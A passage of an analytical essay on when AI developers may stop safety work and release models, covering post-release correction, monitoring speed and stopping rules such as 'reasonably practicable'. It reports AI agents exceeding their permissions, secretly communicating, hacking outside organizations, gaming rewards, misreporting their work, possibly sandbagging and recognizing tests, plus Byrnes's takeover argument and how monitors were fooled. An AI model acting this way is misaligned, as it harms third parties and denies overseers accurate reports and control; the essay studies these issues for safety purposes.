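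Developers could also publish forecasts before a release and compare them with what happens. A company might use the method of Jones and colleagues to predict the number of dangerous answers in the first billion queries, then have people check a large random sample of real conversations as well as the ones its monitors flag. If such forecasts stayed accurate through several releases and new jailbreaks, extrapolating from tests would be much better justified. One large miss after a new attack would show that the forecasts hold only while attackers keep using the same methods.

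To test for recognition, a company could take real queries from consenting users, send copies to the same model in its test environment and compare the failure rates. A persistent gap would give a rough value for s. Kaur also wants researchers to collect real attacks on a large scale, and considers this more urgent than expanding existing benchmarks.

These experiments would reveal little about a harm that occurs once in ten billion queries, because there would be too few cases to check a forecast against. Anyone who is confident that a model won't cause such a harm needs another reason, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or a separate program that blocks the action.

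## Whether failures after release can be caught and undone

Tests will miss some failures, especially rare ones. Developers might release a model anyway if they expect to notice each failure quickly, keep the damage small and repair it. But if one failure could be permanent, for example because an AI took control and nobody could regain it, developers have to finish the relevant safety work before release.

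When a failure can be repaired, the damage depends heavily on speed. If a model fails r times a day, and the developer needs d days to notice the fault and f days to fix it, the number of failures before the fix is about

r × (d + f)

If a model fails 1,000 times a day, a developer who notices after one day and takes another day to fix the fault has 2,000 failures to deal with. A developer who notices after ten weeks and also takes a day to fix it has about 71,000. This calculation doesn't help with a failure that can happen only once.

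### Byrnes's argument that there is no second try

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes argues that some failures of very capable AI would be final. His former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it got there. Byrnes thinks AI developers can similarly run some tests safely on future AIs, but that one day AIs will for the first time be spreading around the world on their own, inventing new technologies, and able to make their power permanent. He writes that the AIs had better make good decisions then, because there will be "no do-overs".

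OpenAI's iterative deployment relies on AI improving gradually, so that developers can learn by trial and error while the stakes are low. Byrnes objects that no safe test resembles a world with millions of AIs that think far faster than people and can restructure society if they choose. He compares the problem to the worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the planned yield, then one with a fifth, and so on, wouldn't help, because every test would look safe until one ignited the atmosphere.

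The analogy works only if the smaller tests give no warning. A weak power-seeking AI might make clumsy attempts to gain power that developers could learn from. Byrnes doubts that people can learn enough from weaker models without a deep understanding of how the AI works. The solar probe example supports his view. The probe's component worked on the first try, but the engineers had detailed models of how it would behave, and nobody has anything comparable for a large language model.

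Byrnes also assumes that AIs will eventually be able to take power irreversibly. Governments and developers could try to prevent this, for instance by never letting any one AI system control too much money, infrastructure or weaponry. Prevention would be harder if people needed some AIs to restrain others, because the AIs might act together.

### Written rules and copies that check one another

One of Byrnes's readers replied that current language models seem fairly easy to align by writing specifications, and mostly don't try to do harm. Many people trust this kind of evidence from real systems more than an abstract argument that future AI will be different. But the reader doubted that models would stay this way, because companies may soon ask a model to design more efficient successors, which might reason in a form that people can't read. Byrnes would compare the models' good record to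 his car's on the dry track. So the reply supports relying on later correction for models much like today's, but it is weaker support for doing so with AIs that could take power.

Another reader, who had worked on high-reliability computer systems, pointed out that developers will have a data center full of AIs. If 99.9% of them are aligned, the task becomes building a reliable system from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about. If each AI misses a dangerous action with probability q, and k AIs check the action independently, the chance that they all miss it is qᵏ. With q at 10%, three checkers would all miss one dangerous action in 1,000.

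Copies of one model may share mistakes, however. If a fraction c of dangerous actions fools every copy, the chance that all k miss one is

c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

If c, the share of dangerous actions that every copy misses, is 5%, then three copies together miss about 5.1% and a hundred copies still miss 5%. Developers could lower c by using different kinds of checker, such as other companies' models, ordinary software and people.

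### What a developer can take back

A developer has several ways to correct a model, and each of them reverses something different.

| Step | What it can reverse | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers | People's access to it | Anything the model or its users have already done |
| Retraining the model or returning to an earlier version | A bad habit that the developer has found | Habits that nobody has noticed |
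| Asking people to delete published weights | Almost nothing, since anyone with a copy can keep it | Use of the copies |
| Repairing the harm | Some losses, such as money or deleted files with a backup | Deaths, or the spread of a secret |

Returning to an earlier version works well when engineers notice a problem early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run in February in which a model began gaming its rewards. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that hadn't mentioned one, and added too many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from an earlier version that didn't have them.

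Nobody can recall published weights, because the developer doesn't control the computers that hold the copies. Published weights also limit what a company achieves by withdrawing a model that it hosts itself. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent models with published weights were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If a company withdraws a closed model because it is too good at hacking, people may therefore be able to download a similarly skilled model within a year.

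### How long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice

Between January and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The incidents are good evidence of how quickly developers notice a serious failure and how well they repair it. They don't show how often a released model would break into systems, because the tested models ran with fewer safeguards than publicly released models have.

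AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on May 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the platform over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

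One OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But when the agents caused an outage in early July, the managers who led the response didn't know the agents had been communicating. They repaired the damaged service, and the tests resumed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says responders had already linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own models to the break-in.

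OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents within about a day. Its Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude then used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The first two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

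| What happened | Began | Developer recognized it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged forbidden messages | May 12 | July 19–20, though one team saw signs in late May | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | July 11 | July 20 | Nine days |
| Claude models attacked three organizations | April, for the earliest attacks | July 24 | Up to about three months |
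| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems | January | August | About seven months |

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's tests acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

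### Repairs and second diagnoses

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. It called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This finding is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about how developers handle models before release.

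Anthropic stopped its hacking tests while it built a monitor that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. It had changed its mind by September 9, after researchers reran the models from various points in the records and edited what the models saw. Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, still attacked when it was given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

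The second diagnosis, that the models were reckless, called for a different fix. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these attacks, but the models would have been just as reckless in the next test with a gap in its containment. Anthropic has also made some progress on the recklessness. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

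These cases give some support to correction after release, since the companies found the failures, nobody lost control of a model for good, and the safeguards are now better. But both discoveries depended heavily on outsiders. OpenAI recognized its models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did. The delays could have been much longer if models had hidden their actions.

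The OpenAI incident also gives some evidence about copies that check one another. Some agents refused to join in, and a few took drastic steps to stop others from transferring private data. One agent recognized an action as unauthorized but went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI hadn't assigned these agents to check each other, so this was not a fair test of such a system. But it shows that one agent can talk another out of a correct judgment, which makes their mistakes less independent.

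### Monitoring fast enough to matter

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

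OpenAI's newer monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Constantin. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour would be much faster than ten weeks, but Claude's malicious package was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. To prevent harm that happens that fast, a monitor has to block the action itself, as Anthropic's new one does.

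Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward and found that they would have missed the package incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this as true too.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Correction after release depends on keeping d, the time it takes to notice a failure, small. If monitoring gets worse, d grows, and a failure can't be repaired until someone notices it. More capable models can also do more damage in the same time. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that safety increasingly depends on investigating incidents afterward. Anthropic's investigators relied mainly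 on reading what Claude wrote as it worked, so they might not have reached their second diagnosis if Claude had reasoned without writing anything down.

### Observations that would change minds

People who rely on correcting failures after release would have reason to reconsider if a monitored model did serious harm for months before anyone noticed. They would also have reason to reconsider if a powerful model failed in a dangerous way that had no milder version in earlier models, because gradual release depends on milder failures as warnings. Developers could test their monitoring without waiting for a disaster. They could run surprise drills in which agents attempt harmless versions of forbidden actions, some under instructions to hide the attempt, and publish how many attempts the monitors caught and how quickly. If the monitors missed many of the hidden attempts, finding few failures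 in ordinary use would be weak evidence of safety.

Someone who accepts Byrnes's argument should worry less if repairs carry over to new situations. For example, a developer might train recklessness out of one model and find that its much more capable successors almost never act recklessly, even on tasks unlike any in their training. Anthropic's 30% is far from that. Byrnes would probably want more than a good record, since the engineers he worked with also checked detailed measurements against their models' predictions. AI researchers could do something similar by examining a model's internal workings, predicting how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and testing the prediction. If they were repeatedly right across several generations of models, developers would have some basis for predicting what an AI would do with its first real chance to take power.

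## Which stopping points can be defended

Companies keep releasing models whose behavior they can't fully predict, so they need a stopping rule, a condition for ending safety work and letting people use the system. A rule is easier to defend if the developer sets it in advance, because an approaching launch makes it tempting to play down remaining doubts. How defensible the rule is also depends on what it compares the system with, whether an outsider could contest the result, and what would require the developer to reopen the decision.

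A developer might stop when a computer has checked every required proof, when tests support an agreed failure rate, when testers almost never find a new kind of failure, or when reviewers have no serious unanswered objections. The developer could also weigh the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it, compare the model with a dangerous level of ability or with other models, or set an end date for the approval.

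To compare these stopping points, suppose a developer builds an agent to manage small firms' files, email and bills, and expects it to do 100 million tasks a year. In ten of 10 million test tasks, the agent deleted files that a firm needed. At that rate, it would do so 100 times a year, costing about $50,000 each time.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

British law requires many employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that supporting every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal replied that some roadways needed support more than others, and that the Board hadn't weighed the risk in the one that collapsed against the cost of making it safe.

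Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner of a mine must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may omit a safeguard only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner also has to prove the disproportion. In symbols, the owner may omit a safeguard only if

C > D × B

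where C is its cost, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and D is a factor greater than 1. The courts have never fixed D. In the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive told the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant that D might be up to 3 for risks to workers, and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public.

Suppose a monitor that double-checks the office agent's deletions would cost $9 million a year and prevent 80 of the 100 incidents, a benefit worth $4 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. With D at 3, the developer could refuse only if the monitor cost more than $12 million, so the developer has to install it. Paying people to approve every deletion might prevent the other 20 incidents, a benefit worth $1 million, but would cost $60 million. The developer may stop without adding this step, although about 20 firms a year will still lose files.

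The rule therefore gives a definite stopping point without requiring zero risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reach zero risk. An outsider can contest the result by finding a cheaper monitor. In practice, British inspectors usually start by checking whether a firm follows established good practice, and do the arithmetic only in less familiar cases. Frontier AI has little established practice, so developers would have to depend on the arithmetic more often.

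The arithmetic is unreliable when nobody knows the probability of harm. Suppose criminals could use the office agent for an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and another $9 million safeguard would halve the chance. With D at 3, the developer must buy the safeguard only if the yearly chance of such an attack is above about 1 in 1,700. One expert might estimate 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and no feasible test would show who was right. The burden of proof helps because a developer that can't show the chance is low hasn't shown gross disproportion either.

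Competition distorts the measure of sacrifice, because Asquith counted time as part of it. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the office agent's developer expects to lose $20 million of business for each week of delay, four more weeks of testing cost $80 million. If the tests would prevent $10 million of harm, the developer could call their cost grossly disproportionate. But customers who go to a rival still get an agent, so most of the $80 million is a loss to the company and not to society. Every developer could use the same reasoning to skip the tests. A regulator could refuse to count business lost to rivals, or require the same tests of every developer.

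### Capability thresholds

Many frontier developers base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a good policy of this kind would work. The company first states how much risk it will accept, then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for the safeguards that the sign triggers. If the safeguards can't meet that standard, the company pauses development or release.

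The office agent's developer might decide that its monitors must catch 99% of staged attacks if the agent can solve at least 50 of 100 tasks that involve breaking into well-defended networks. The agent solves 31, so the developer can release it without those monitors. The developer thinks the agent would become dangerous at around 70, but sets the threshold at 50 because users may get it to solve more tasks than the testers did.

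If a developer stops when tests show that its model is below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, it doesn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster that the model is too weak to cause, and outsiders with access can repeat the tests. Once a model crosses the threshold, though, the developer needs another rule to decide when the safeguards are good enough. A threshold also covers only the dangers somebody thought to measure.

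Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, with totals from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness was avoidable. Some of these policies have changed since.

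In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's policy, the Preparedness Framework. As Constantin reports, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and decided to rewrite the policy, most of which dated from December 2023. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which both meet the Critical threshold, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet.

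The threshold led OpenAI to slow down and add monitoring, but the company also rewrote its rules just as one of them began to matter. It may have had good reasons, since the old policy predated the kind of model it was now building. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies don't log and justify such changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a standard has been improved or weakened.

Some critics want governments to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power that companies use for AI research. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers such a cap to a rule that blocks models above a threshold until safeguards catch up (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He still wants governments to be able to block models, but expects disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. However,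 a cap would slow safe and unsafe research alike.

### No worse than what is already available

A developer can also argue that its model adds no danger because people can already get an equally dangerous one. This argument is sometimes reasonable, since withholding a new model protects few people if anyone can download one that is just as good at hacking.

The objection is that the standard can fall for everyone. Several of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied measured risk relative to competitors, which could let them weaken their standards together. Suppose the best office agents wipe needed files once in a million tasks, and then a careless company releases one that does so three times in a million. Under this rule, every other developer can stop safety work at three in a million.

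Standards can fall even when nobody is obviously careless. If tests can't detect a difference of less than 10%, a model that is 10% worse than the last one may pass as "no worse". After ten releases, each compared with the one before, the failure rate could be

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original. A developer can prevent this by comparing each new model with the same older one, or with what people can do without AI. That amounts to a fixed limit on risk, and the developer then has to explain why that much risk is acceptable.

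### Approval with an end date

Approval can also lapse automatically. Most British cars more than three years old need a new inspection every year, even if their owners have noticed nothing wrong. If approval for an AI model lapsed in the same way, the developer would have to argue again that the model is safe or withdraw it. The EU code requires reviews at least once a year, but an overdue review doesn't automatically take a model off the market.

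How long approval should last depends on how quickly things change. Suppose changes that undermine the safety case happen λ times a year on average, a review takes place every T years, and each review finds and fixes them. The case is then out of date for a share of the time equal to about

λT / 2

as long as that share is small. With one such change every four years, the case would be out of date about 12% of the time under yearly reviews and 3% under quarterly ones. An end date doesn't determine how safe the system must be to win approval in the first place, so a developer always needs another rule as well.

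### How the rules compare

| Rule | Fixed in advance? | Relative to what? | Can an outsider contest it? | What reopens it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proof checked | Yes | A formal specification and world model | Yes, by challenging the assumptions | A false assumption |
| Statistical bound reached | Yes, if the developer sets the rate and the number of tests first | The situations in the tests | Yes, with the test records | A new model or a new kind of use |
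| Few new failures | Yes | What the testers tried | Partly, by trying other methods | A new kind of failure |
| No open defeater | The procedure is, but not the list of doubts | What reviewers can think of | Yes, by raising a doubt | A serious new doubt |
| Reasonably practicable | The test is, but not the result | The cost of further safeguards | Yes, with the developer's estimates | A cheaper safeguard or a higher estimate of risk |
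| Below a capability threshold | Yes, unless the company rewrites it | A level of ability that seems dangerous | Yes, with access to the model | Better prompts, tools or training |
| No worse than others | No | Models already available | Yes, by testing both models | A safer market, if the developer checks again |
| Approval that expires | Yes | The calendar | Yes, by reading the date | The end date |

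The rules give different results for the office agent. Suppose its payments go through a gateway with a proved daily limit, and its developer agreed in advance to accept at most two wiped sets of files per million tasks. If the agent wipes ten sets in ten million tasks, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 17, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7 per million, which is below the developer's threshold.

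| Rule | Result for the office agent | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Every proof checked | Pass: it can't exceed the payment limit | A firm leaves a card number where the agent can read it |
| Statistical bound reached | Pass: 1.7 per million against a limit of 2 | Real firms' files are messier than the test files |
| Few new failures | Pass: only one kind has appeared just once in ten million tasks | Testers try a new approach |
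| No open defeater | Fail: the agent sometimes writes that a task looks like a test | Evidence that it behaves the same way in real use |
| Reasonably practicable | Fail: the $9 million monitor is missing | The developer installs the monitor |
| Below a capability threshold | Pass: 31 hacking tasks against a limit of 50 | Better prompts raise the score to 55 |
| No worse than others | Pass: a rival's agent wipes files three times per million tasks | The rival fixes its agent |
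| Approval that expires | No result before release | Not applicable |

Five rules would allow the release and two would block it, but the decision shouldn't rest on that count. If the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, its passes on the failure rate and on new failures are weak evidence of safety. It might also have performed below its ability on the hacking tasks, which would make that pass unreliable too. This unresolved doubt weakens three of the five passes but doesn't affect the proof about payments.

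The statistical rule and the reasonably practicable rule also disagree about the same harm. The failure rate is within the agreed limit, which satisfies the first rule, but an affordable monitor would cut it by 80%, so the second rule requires the monitor. The developer should install it, which would also reduce the doubt about the tests because the monitor checks deletions during real use. The developer could then offer the agent to a few firms that keep good backups and see whether it behaves as it did in testing.

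### What developers did in 2026

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The condition for pausing under the old policy was public, although Anthropic itself judged whether it was met.

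A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended companies' reluctance to stop alone. The reader argued that if a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves fast, and a 60% chance when a less careful rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. The conclusion follows from those estimates, but each company can choose estimates that make it look like the careful one.

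Later in the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. The table shows how much outsiders could learn about the conditions for going ahead. It also covers two proposals.

| Decision or proposal | Condition for going ahead | Public? | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Do well enough on alignment tests | Partly: OpenAI named two tests but apparently no pass mark | No |
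| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Do well enough on safety tests, with enough safeguards | Partly: OpenAI published results | Partly: readers can compare it with GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic delays its next model's pretraining from November to January | Reach a higher standard of security and alignment | Only the expected date | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Let the time pass | Yes | Yes, with access to company records |
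| Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Let the time pass, unless an agency extends it | Yes | Yes, for an agency with access |
| OpenAI proposes successive thresholds | Show at each one that the safeguards are sufficient | No: the details are open | Not yet |

OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within its authorized scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

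In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) praises the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. Some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic, so OpenAI had a clear reason not to scrap the model. It planned to build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next release, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. The reporting problem sounds similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been much milder this time, but without a pass mark, outsiders can't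 tell why OpenAI accepted one model and rejected the other.

Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a low standard. Jasper Jackson cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, so a new model could match it and still have the same fault. Mowshowitz adds that equal scores may mean safety is getting worse, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

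Anthropic's training delay shows how hard it is to check a standard that only the company knows. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. Another of StanislavKrym's readers asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. A third replied that a fake pause would probably prompt somebody to blow the whistle. That offers some protection, but it does not replace a test.

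The waiting periods are much easier to check. They are meant to slow AI's contribution to building better AI, and Lifland has estimated their likely effect, though with great uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

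By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But a waiting rule doesn't require anyone to learn anything, so a developer could wait 14 days, find nothing because it hardly looked, and still comply. An agency would also have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

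OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits would be relative to human ability and could rise over time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but hasn't specified the first threshold or what would count as passing. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The current version has no fixed thresholds or outside reviewers, but the criticism would be unfair to a finished version that had both.

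### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and manage risks from models they use internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which partly addresses the worry about unexplained revisions. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

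SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't define how small the chance of such an incident must be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies power to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

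Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies also have an incentive to make vague promises, since a promise to "consider" a pause is hard to break. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers some practices that go beyond the law. Breaking those extra commitments may therefore not violate SB 53.

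The EU's rules also leave companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so neither law defines "safe enough" for a general-purpose model. Ordinary liability law comes closer because it requires companies to take reasonable care, but a developer may not know on release day whether a court would later agree that it did. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants the duty of reasonable care to continue alongside new regulation and does not want compliance with AI laws to protect a company from lawsuits.

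### Evidence that one rule works better

Developers could record each rule's result before every release, then compare the results with what happened over the next year. Suppose they did this for 40 models, and eight went on to cause serious incidents. One rule would have blocked seven of the harmful models and 16 of the 32 others. A second would have blocked five harmful models and two others. The first rule would have prevented two more incidents but caused 14 more needless delays, so it is better if an incident is more than seven times as bad as a delay.

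If a company held back a model, this record would have a gap, because nobody would find out whether the model would have caused harm. Researchers could fill part of the gap by applying the rules to models with deliberately hidden faults. They could also give several independent panels the same evidence about a model. If the panels often disagreed about whether any serious defeater remained but agreed about whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, that would favor using the threshold, as long as it also caught the dangerous models.

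An independent laboratory could also test the worry about comparisons with rivals by running the same private tests on each year's leading models. If failure rates stayed steady or fell at companies that relied on such comparisons, the worry would look exaggerated. If failure rates rose together at those companies but not at companies with fixed limits, the case for fixed limits would be much stronger.
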